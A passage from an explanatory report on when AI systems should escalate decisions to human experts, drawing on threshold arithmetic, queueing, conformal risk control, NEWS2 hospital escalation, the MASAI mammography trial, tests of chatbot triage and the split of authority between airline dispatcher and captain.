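The formula assumes a reviewer is always free. Suppose 3,000 cases a day fall below the threshold of 0.95 and reviewers can take 1,000. Sending all of them would add 2,000 cases to the backlog every day. If reviewers took cases in order of arrival, they would review some at 0.94 while others at 0.60 went unchecked.

The better approach is to rank cases by expected benefit, (*e* − *m*) × *W* − *R*, and review the top 1,000. Say that every mistake costs 400, the expert is perfect and the 1,000th case has a score of 0.80. Its review prevents 80 of expected loss and costs 20, so the last slot is worth 60 more than the organisation pays for it. This 60 is the implicit price of a review slot. Adding it to the review cost gives 1 − 80/400, or 0.80, which is the threshold that fills exactly 1,000 slots. It also means that the organisation should buy more reviews if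 it can get them for less than 80 each. (Section 6 describes a bank that capped its alerts to fit its staff.)

When the stakes vary, ranking cases by the benefit of expert review differs from ranking them by uncertainty. A 10% chance of a mistake that does 2,000 units of harm deserves more attention than a 30% chance of one that does 100. The expert must also be able to change the outcome. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) argues that medical readers' extra knowledge is useful only if it could move a case across the threshold between two actions. The gain over simpler rankings depends on how common such cases are. When they were rare and clustered near the threshold, picking the cases closest to it already worked well.

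Demand and staffing also change during the day, so a fixed threshold will be too strict at some hours and too loose at others. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Their rule sends a post to review only if the harm avoided would outweigh the delay caused to other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that, when posts stay visible for a long time, the rule handles changing arrivals and staffing better than using only AI or only people.

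Even a threshold that sends exactly 1,000 cases a day on average would be too high. In standard queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of reviewers' time in use. This factor is 4 at 80% use, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as use approaches 100%. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) add in *Queue & AI* that waits grow with the variability of the work, so a few escalations that come back for lengthy correction can slow the queue more than the average review time suggests.

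In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking an AI draft is worthwhile only if its risk of error exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the cost of the delay that an hour of review causes, *κ* measures how quickly review finds errors and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises *θ*, so reviewers rationally let riskier drafts pass. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common raised the risk threshold for checking from about 11% to 33%. The parameters are invented, but busy periods and hard cases often coincide. An organisation that lets its threshold move with the queue therefore needs a limit beyond which it adds staff or holds cases back.

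### Language models with congested experts

An organisation may have to learn how accurate its model is while the queue is running. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model that answers questions and can defer any of them to a pool of experts. The model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system learns how accurate the answers at each confidence level are only from deferred questions, once an expert has finished with them.

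Their threshold has the familiar form of 1 minus the marginal cost of deferral divided by the cost of a mistake. The marginal cost includes the review and the extra waiting that one more case causes, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. A simple formula that counts only the review cost would set the threshold at 0.75, but under these settings the best threshold is never higher than about 0.69, even with an empty queue.

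The policy, called KL-PBD, uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy for each confidence level. The estimate starts at zero for a level with no completed reviews, so the system tends to defer those questions until it has evidence. This prevents an error that occurred in a simpler version, which used plain averages. A few lucky early answers could make a confidence level look reliable, after which the simpler version stopped deferring those questions and received no more reviews to correct its estimate.

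Saketos and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured each policy's extra loss compared with a policy that knew every accuracy from the start. On the mathematics problems, confidence was informative, and simply trusting it worked about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, confidence was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Trusting confidence there led to 20 to 65 times the extra loss of a more aggressive variant of KL-PBD, which did best on every test. Accounting for the queue generally helped a great deal when experts were slow and not at all when they answered immediately.

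These results support adjusting the threshold as the queue changes, but the study used answer keys that were never wrong in place of human experts. With real experts, the threshold would start from *e* instead of 1, and their mistakes would also add errors to the labels the system learns from.

### Fixing an error rate instead

An organisation that doesn't want to put a price on mistakes can set a maximum error rate. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues, turns this limit into a threshold. Suppose the limit is 5% and the organisation has 999 past cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, it counts the cases that the system would have accepted and got wrong, adds one, and divides by 1,000. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the result at or below 0.05, which allows up to 49 accepted mistakes. *CARE* (2026) states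 the full theorem, which guarantees that the next case has at most a 5% chance of being both accepted and wrong, averaged over the possible sets of past cases.

The proof makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order. It also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this second condition lets the search stop at the first threshold that meets the limit. The number of accepted mistakes satisfies this condition, but many other losses do not.

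In *CRC-Router*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 14 findings on chest X-rays with a limit of 5%. Accepting every prediction gave an average error rate of 9.2%. Their router accepted 91.3% of predictions, and accepted mistakes fell to 3.9% of all cases. Thirteen findings met the limit, but pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) exceeded it at 5.9%. When Li and colleagues attached the router to an existing AI agent and used the agent's own image classifier, the average was 4.8%, but only 7 of the 14 findings met the limit.

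The guarantee is weaker than "5% error rate" suggests, because it counts the system's mistakes as a share of all cases, including those it escalates. A system that decides only 10% of cases and gets half of them wrong still meets it. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) warns that the bound does not cover the error rate among automated decisions and is not guaranteed to hold in every run. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats total risk and risk per accepted case as separate targets, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier has controlled.

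A limit on overall error can also let a model miss every case of a rare condition. For hernia, accepting every prediction produced mistakes on only 1.1% of X-rays, so the 5% limit required no escalation. If 1% of patients have a condition, a model that always answers "absent" meets the limit but misses all of them. A hospital that cares about missed disease should instead limit the share of affected patients missed, which conformal risk control also allows. Any limit also depends on which answers are treated as correct. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) escalates uncertain comparisons to stronger models and guarantees how often language-model judges agree with human ones, but the human judges can be wrong.

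The most serious threat is change over time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past data alone cannot certify the current error rate. Imagine two banks with identical records up to today. None of the payments approved this week at one bank are fraudulent, while all of those approved at the other are. Any rule based on the records will treat the banks alike, so a guarantee requires an assumption about how fast fraud can change.

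Deng's solution is to state the assumption and add a safety margin for it. Suppose a bank allows 1% fraud among automatic approvals and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If its audit results are 30 days old on average, the upper confidence limit on past fraud must be 0.7% or lower. If fraud actually rises twice as fast, the bank can guarantee only that fraud is at most 1.3%. The bank must audit a random sample of automatic approvals, because ordinary reviews cover only the cases that looked suspicious.

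Audits also take up reviewer time that automation was meant to save. In simulations on two payment datasets and one of Bitcoin transactions, Deng could automate 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions if nothing changed over time, but the total review workload was still 24%, 46% and 43% of cases. On the Bitcoin data, checking automated decisions therefore took more work than reviewing the cases left for people. Auditing less would have saved work, but the bank would have needed longer to gather enough evidence to automate.

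### Can anyone price a missed cancer?

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary procedure. This is the standard reply to the many people who object to the cost calculation because a missed cancer can't be given a cost. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at 20% risk are four to one. By the same calculation, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* finds that escalating samples to an expert at 5% risk treats a missed malignancy as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, while escalating at 30% treats it as about 2.3 times as bad. The 5% melanoma threshold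 in Section 1 therefore also implies a ratio of 19, whether or not anyone intended it.

Methods for setting a threshold imply how bad a mistake is, even when they don't state it. Blum and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, this treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 173 false alarms. That ratio comes from how rare cancer was in the data, not from a judgement about how bad it is to miss one. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* looks for the best recall rate on a curve of Dutch screening results, at the point where a higher rate would bring "relatively little gain". Someone still has to decide how much gain would justify a higher rate. A fixed error rate also implies a judgement about mistakes. If it produces a threshold of 0.90 when the expert is always right and each review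 costs 20, the organisation is acting as though a mistake cost 200.

This reply shows that organisations cannot avoid trade-offs, but not that they can work out how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a study of bowel cancer screening, the median patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, and the median professional 1,250. The patients' figure was at the top of the measured range, so their true limit may be higher. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, people would accept only 205 extra false positives to prevent one death. The tests and the questions differ, but it is odd for preventing a death to be worth so much less than finding a cancer. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards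 the use of AI in mammography* also wanted AI set to high sensitivity, even after hearing that it would cause more false alarms. These answers are good evidence that people will accept more false alarms to avoid missing disease, but poor evidence of the exact ratio. An organisation can try a range of ratios and see whether the threshold changes much.

Critics of expected-cost rules have a better argument about cases that should go to a person whatever the score. *Right-to-Act* (2026) proposes a list of conditions that must all hold before a system acts, such as having the authority to act or being able to reverse the action. A high score on one condition cannot make up for failing another. An expected-cost rule would allow that, because a small enough chance of error can justify any action whose errors are assigned a finite cost.

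Doubt about the score fits the formula most easily of the reasons Section 1 gives for such rules. With no data on a group of patients, there is no reliable *m*, and KL-PBD's starting estimate of zero leads to escalating the whole group, just as a categorical rule would. Other rules come from outside the formula. The NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers, and Blum and colleagues consider it neither ethical nor legal to recall women on the AI's decision alone. But categorical rules use the same limited reviewers. If they fill 400 of the 1,000 daily slots with cases the model would almost always get right, 400 riskier cases go unreviewed. An organisation should therefore keep its list of categorical rules short and count the riskier cases they displace.

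### Who should choose

Whoever configures the software often chooses the threshold. Studies covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reported cuts of 38% to 63% in reading workload, and the review notes that the operator determines the size of the cut by choosing the threshold. The law may also leave the choice open. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that deciding what is appropriate is a value judgement as well as a technical one.

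Proposals differ on who should make that judgement. Deng gives it to the managers who own the risk, who set limits before anyone looks at the audit results. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that the people affected agree on binding thresholds before deployment, using voting methods to combine conflicting views. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that trade-offs between values in government need democratic approval, and warns of "values laundering", in which a technical system hides a political choice. Patients and professionals differed more than threefold on bowel screening, so who decides can matter more than any refinement of the model. A vote on every fraud threshold would be impractical, but a hospital could ask patients to help decide how much weight to give a missed cancer and leave the estimates of *e* and *m* to its data team.

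Whoever sets the cost of a mistake also needs a say over staffing. In the example with 3,000 cases and 1,000 slots, the organisation had set that cost at 400. The shortage of reviewers lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the same threshold it would have had with enough reviewers and a cost of 100.

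## How do hospitals decide when a case goes to a more senior clinician?

Hospitals wrote escalation rules long before they used AI. The standard one in the NHS is the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) introduced it in 2012 and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2, which the College's *The National Early Warning Score* still lists as the latest version. Nurses calculate the score from measurements they already take at the bedside, and the total determines who comes to see the patient and how soon. The score uses simple addition rather than machine learning, but anyone writing a rule for an AI system has to settle the same questions about thresholds, responders, deadlines and exceptions.

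### Scoring one patient

Nurses score breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement gets 0 points in its healthy range and up to 3 as it moves outside it. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the maximum total is 20. Suppose a man is in hospital with a chest infection, and a nurse takes these measurements at 2 pm and again at 6 pm.

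| Measurement | 2 pm | Points | 6 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 112 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 92 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 | 38.6°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **6** |

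No single reading at 6 pm is extreme, but the total has crossed the threshold of 5. At 7 pm the man becomes confused. New confusion scores 3 points, which raises his total to 9 even if nothing else has changed. If the nurse can't tell whether the confusion is new, the rule is to assume it is new.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists who responds at each level. The College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) sets the deadlines, which apply when the score is new for that patient.

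| Score | Who responds | Deadline for assessment | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody extra | None | At least every 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate | None set | At least every 4–6 hours |
| 3 points on one measurement | The ward's medical team | "Urgent", no set time | At least hourly |
| 5–6 | A clinician or team competent in acute illness | 60 minutes | At least hourly |
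| 7 or more | A team with critical care skills, including airway management | 30 minutes, then a senior review within 60 minutes if there is no improvement | Every 30 minutes at first, with continuous monitoring |

At 2 pm, the nurse could settle the man's case alone. At 6 pm, the nurse had to call someone who would come within an hour, and at 7 pm, someone who would come within half an hour.

Because he has an infection, a second set of rules applies. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* says that at a score of 7 or more, a doctor in at least the second year after medical school should assess the patient urgently and refer the case to a senior decision maker as soon as possible. For adults, NICE's *Suspected sepsis* defines the senior decision maker as a doctor in at least the third year of specialty training, or equivalent. Staff judge whether to involve a consultant, the most senior grade.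 The man should get antibiotics within an hour of the score that put him at high risk, so by 8 pm. At a score of 1 to 4, doctors can delay antibiotics for up to six hours while they look for a more specific diagnosis.

### Why the thresholds are 5 and 7

The Royal College of Physicians did not put a price on a missed deterioration. Its working group looked at how often each possible threshold would call someone to the bedside, and at how well the score predicted deaths in hospital compared with other scoring systems. In a typical large hospital, about 20% of sets of observations reach 5 and about 10% reach 7. (Section 9 covers what frequent alerts do to the people who receive them.)

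The Royal College of Physicians reports outcomes for 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis. Within 30 days, 5.5% of those with a first score of 0–4 had died, compared with 11.3% at 5–6, 13.3% at 7–8 and 27.6% at 9 or more. These figures support a threshold of 5 better than a threshold of 7, since the risk doubles at 5, barely rises at 7 and doubles again at 9. But patients with higher scores presumably got faster treatment, which would have saved some of them and made the risk at those scores look lower than it was. Any hospital that checks a threshold using records from after the rule came in has the same problem.

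### Exceptions to the score

More than one in twenty of the low-scoring sepsis patients died, so staff need a way to escalate a patient whose score looks fine. Under NEWS2, clinical concern always overrides the score. But a nurse who thinks the score exaggerates the danger must still pass the decision to someone more senior. Staff should write down any reason for not acting.

Adding up points can also hide a single dangerous reading. A patient with a pulse of 38 and otherwise normal measurements scores only 3, which is in the low band. The rules therefore call for a separate urgent review whenever one measurement scores 3. The first version of NEWS treated a single score of 3 as seriously as a total of 5, but the Royal College of Physicians downgraded it after experience showed that a single extreme value was a much less specific predictor of a bad outcome. A rule that reacted only to extreme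 readings, however, would miss a patient who reached a total of 12 without any measurement scoring 3.

Some people's normal readings look abnormal. Doctors aim to keep oxygen saturation at 88–92% in certain patients with chronic lung disease who retain carbon dioxide, so NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for them. A saturation of 90% on air scores 3 on the ordinary scale and 0 on the second. A saturation of 97% on extra oxygen scores 0 on the ordinary scale and 3 on the second, because too much oxygen is dangerous for these patients. The Royal College of Physicians warned in 2020 that hospitals often used the second scale for people with no evidence of the condition. That mistake lowers the scores of patients who really are short of oxygen, without alerting anyone.

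Doctors can also raise or lower the trigger for an individual patient after assessing them. If the ward lacks the equipment for one measurement, staff still calculate the score and mark it as incomplete. If they have the equipment but cannot get a reading, they should respond immediately.

Covid-19 exposed another gap in NEWS2, which adds the same 2 points for any amount of extra oxygen, so a patient whose need for oxygen was rising fast could keep the same score. The Royal College of Physicians kept the score unchanged and added a rule that any increase in a Covid-19 patient's oxygen requirement should lead to a call to a competent decision maker. A hospital could add a similar rule alongside an AI system's score when it finds a kind of deterioration that the score misses.

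The thresholds apply only in hospital. The 2020 guidance says nobody has determined them for patients in the community. For suspected sepsis in the community, NICE's *Evaluating risk* uses a list of warning signs instead of a total score. Any one high-risk sign, such as new confusion or at least 25 breaths a minute, is enough to send the patient for emergency care.

### Why services accept more false alarms than misses

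Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage is a missed escalation, in which a patient gets less urgent care than they need, and over-triage is an unnecessary escalation.

Trauma services accept much more over-triage than under-triage. An ambulance crew has to decide at the roadside, without a scan, whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre. Taking someone with minor injuries there wastes some staff time, but taking someone with internal bleeding to a hospital that cannot operate may cause a fatal delay.

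Serious injuries are also rare, so a given percentage of seriously injured patients is far fewer people than the same percentage of everyone else. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 injured patients need the trauma centre. A service cuts under-triage from 10% to 4% of them, but over-triage rises from 20% to 30% of the other 950. Three more seriously injured people reach the right hospital, and 95 more people make an unnecessary trip. By the reasoning in Section 3, a service that accepts this exchange is treating a missed major injury as at least about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

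That ratio cannot rise indefinitely, because patients compete for the same staff and beds. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that over-triage can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes. When a department is full, a false alarm for one patient can delay care for another who is really ill.

### AI triage in emergency departments

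In October, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They could pool four studies of AI that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults. The average AUROC, the measure of ranking used in Section 2, was 0.874. Results varied a lot between studies, and the expected AUROC in a new setting ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI outperformed the alternative by 0.065 to 0.120.

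This is good evidence that the models rank patients well. But a triage nurse has to put each patient into a category, and many of the studies did not report how the models performed at particular thresholds or whether their probabilities were accurate. A model can rank patients well and still escalate far too many of them, as happened at the London breast screening sites in Section 3.

Ashour and El-Banna also projected that, over 10,000 emergency visits, AI might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low figures go together and the high figures go together, there would be three or four more false escalations for each extra critical case found. Most emergency departments would probably accept that readily. However, the projection depends on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold sits, and readers can't judge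 whether those assumptions are realistic without the missing threshold results.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of AI routing comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. It tested its routing rule on women as they were being screened, whereas CoDoC's developers used past records.

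Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of reading mammograms in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of examinations. The developers had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, so the threshold for a second reader was based on a share of the workload rather than the harm of a missed cancer.

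AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Radiologists could send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together, and they did this about equally often in both groups. The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as "extra-high risk". Radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score went to the standard two readers.

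| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload fell by 44.2%, and the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening with only seven more false positives. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 between the AI group's rate and the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had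 decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20. So the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by that standard, but not that it reduced interval cancers. An 18% increase, the upper end of the interval, would mean about one more interval cancer per 3,000 women.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomised groups of this size should have had nearly the same number. The rise in sensitivity therefore needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers that AI helped find would not have appeared as interval cancers. Either the next screening round would have caught them or they would never have caused harm.

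The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether AI led to overdiagnosis. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. But low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, did not increase, and the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

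MASAI also cannot show how much of the result came from the routing, because the AI also gave radiologists information as they read. For examinations scoring 8 or more, it marked suspicious areas on the image, which radiologists turned on after first reading without them. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues intended a high score to make them look harder and a low score to make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman.

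Removing the second reader from about 92% of examinations saves work, but it is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found. Those more likely came from the marks and scores that the AI showed readers. A screening programme that used AI only to choose the number of readers might therefore save as much work but find fewer cancers than double reading. To separate the effects, a trial would need a third group in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them no marks or scores.

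Other trials suggest that such details matter. Hernström and colleagues cite two prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to a single reader in different ways and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% in MASAI. Those studies mostly used other software, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference. The increase in MASAI was only 20% in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest it may have grown partly because radiologists learned to use the AI better as they heard which recalled women had cancer, which fits the evidence on feedback in Section 1.

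The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. The best threshold varied considerably between machines in the Swiss study in Section 3, so a score of 10 may not be the right threshold for other programmes.

### Chatbots that advise patients directly

A nurse using NEWS2 and a radiologist in MASAI can both overrule the score, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home may have nobody to overrule the chatbot's answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional, so for them the chatbot's advice works as an escalation rule.

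OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each presented under 16 conditions. The system under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. Making it more cautious would reduce the first figure but increase the second. With both this high, the main problem is that the system does not separate urgent from non-urgent cases well enough, which changing the threshold for urgency cannot fix.

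The emergency figure, though, comes from only four of the cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). If each ran under all 16 conditions, 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses. The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use it.

When the critics reran the same four cases, under-triage was 17% in the original, artificial format and 50% when the answers were in free text, so the artificial format can't simply be blamed for making chatbots look dangerous. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, one level below emergency care, and 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient was asked to check or report.

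Whether "same day" is soon enough depends on the illness. The emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged included diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can become fatal within hours. Conditional advice may work well if the patient can check the sign it depends on and reports back. A single-message test cannot measure this, and *CARE-Bench* similarly points out that such a test can't show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

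Newer general chatbots under-triaged less often than ChatGPT Health, but the cases and scoring were different, so the lower rates do not measure progress. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of these chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

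The balance of errors is also a concern. ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged in 8 of its 150 responses, or at most 8% of its responses to lower-risk cases, and it under-triaged high-risk cases at about the same rate. A trauma service would accept many more false alarms to reduce under-triage.

The chatbots' confidence ratings do not help find their mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence along with its triage decision. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. A rule that escalated low-confidence answers would have caught none of these emergencies.

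A developer could instead use a fixed list of warning signs that always lead to emergency advice, as NICE does for suspected sepsis in the community. Someone still has to recognise the signs, and in the breathing study the chatbots identified every warning sign in 68% to 88% of high-risk responses. A separate program or a set of direct questions might be more reliable. Checking some of NICE's signs, such as blood pressure, also takes equipment that many people don't have at home.

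## How do airlines divide decisions between software, dispatcher and captain?

US airlines share the decision to fly between two people, rather than escalating it from junior to senior staff as hospitals do. Before a scheduled flight leaves, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher on the ground must both agree that it can go safely. The dispatcher plans the route, monitors the weather and follows the flight until it lands. Dispatchers need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Software now suggests some routes, but people remain legally responsible for the flight. On charter flights, the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place and may delegate the tasks but not the responsibility for them.

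### One flight, from plan to arrival

Suppose an airline plans a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Software computes a route with its altitudes, flying time and fuel, and the dispatcher checks it against the weather and air traffic. Some requirements leave no room for judgement. The aircraft must carry a minimum fuel reserve, and the plan must name an alternate airport if the forecast at San Antonio is worse than a fixed limit. Like the categorical rules in Section 1, these requirements cannot be overridden by confidence in the route.

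The dispatcher then prepares a dispatch release, which sets the conditions for the flight. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control*, section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. By signing the release, both agree to all its terms, according to the FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), which advises airlines on how to follow the regulations.

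The dispatcher and the captain must both agree that a flight is safe before it departs. If either thinks it cannot operate safely as planned, the dispatcher has to cancel it or issue a new release. Suppose each person overlooks 10% of unsafe plans and objects to 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook only 1% of the unsafe plans, but at least one of them objects to nearly 10% of the safe ones. Airlines can accept the extra objections because a delay does far less harm than a crash. The 1% figure is too low if both people rely on the same faulty information.

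An hour into the flight, thunderstorms start to build over Texas. The dispatcher must send the captain any information the flight needs for safety, and the two reassess the plan. Both must agree to any change to the release. But the captain commands the aircraft. In an emergency, the captain can take whatever action seems necessary and depart from normal procedures as far as safety requires. This can include continuing the flight despite a condition the dispatcher considers unsafe, if the captain judges that continuing is safer.

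A dispatcher may believe there is an emergency when the captain does not. Under an FAA legal interpretation (2010), the dispatcher must tell the captain about the emergency, find out what the captain has decided and record the decision, but cannot declare an emergency against the captain's judgement. The dispatcher may declare one alone, and take any action that seems necessary, only if they cannot reach the captain or lose contact.

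| Decision | Captain | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Release the flight | Must agree | Must agree |
| Stop an unsafe flight before departure | One objection is enough | One objection is enough |
| Amend the release en route | Must agree | Must agree |
| Declare an emergency in flight | Can act alone | Can act alone only if the captain is out of contact |

Authority passes to the dispatcher when contact with the captain fails, but disagreement alone does not transfer it. A rule for an AI system needs a similar provision for an expert who doesn't answer. Otherwise, the designers leave it to chance whether the case waits, goes to someone else or proceeds without review.

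### Protecting the dispatcher's attention

A dispatcher at Alaska Airlines typically has about 20 flights to route, according to Kwon's report in the magazine *Aerospace America*. If one has an emergency, the other 19 still need attention. The FAA warns that the extra work can lead to mistakes that endanger those flights. It advises airlines to write a procedure for isolating the emergency, moving the dispatcher's other flights to a qualified colleague and bringing in more help if necessary.

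A dispatcher with a flight in trouble keeps that flight and hands off the routine ones, which reverses the usual handoff. The dispatcher already knows the troubled flight, and explaining it to someone else would take time that the crew may not have. Routine flights need less explanation. When an expert at a hospital or bank gets one very demanding escalation, the rest of that expert's queue could likewise move to a colleague who has room for it.

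The FAA also tries to protect dispatchers and captains from commercial pressure. After a fatal airline accident in January 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, recommended that airlines stop suggesting that a flight continue for the sake of the schedule. The FAA advises that manuals should clearly separate business management from control of flights, and that people without authority over a flight must not interfere with those who have it. Managers can still cancel flights in advance without consulting the dispatcher, for reasons such as a lack of resources.

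US law now also restricts where dispatchers can work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FAA let a few airlines' dispatchers work from home. Congress banned the practice in 2024, and *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), which the FAA published in May 2026, proposes adding the ban to the agency's regulations. Dispatchers would have to work in an approved centre unless an emergency made it unusable. An airline that moved them elsewhere would have to tell the FAA within 24 hours, and would need approval to keep them at any one location for more than 14 consecutive days.

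There is little evidence for the proposed ban on remote dispatching. The FAA knows of no accidents associated with the practice and says it cannot estimate the ban's benefits. The ban would cost nothing, because no airline currently uses remote dispatching. The FAA's concerns about alternate sites are practical, such as whether they have secure internet access, proper communication equipment and freedom from distractions. These are reasonable things to check for any expert who receives urgent cases, whether or not they justify a ban.

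### Four flights and three versions of a tool

The flight from Cheyenne comes from an experiment. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights that had run into bad weather and asked what each aircraft should do. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten used each version of a planning tool:

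- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map point by point, and the computer worked out the time, fuel and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
- In the automatic version, they had both of these functions, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

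On the Cheyenne flight, storms were scattered along the route south. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. This was a poor choice because summer storms in Texas can grow and merge quickly, and the computer had treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, but the computer proposed it only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and light rain.

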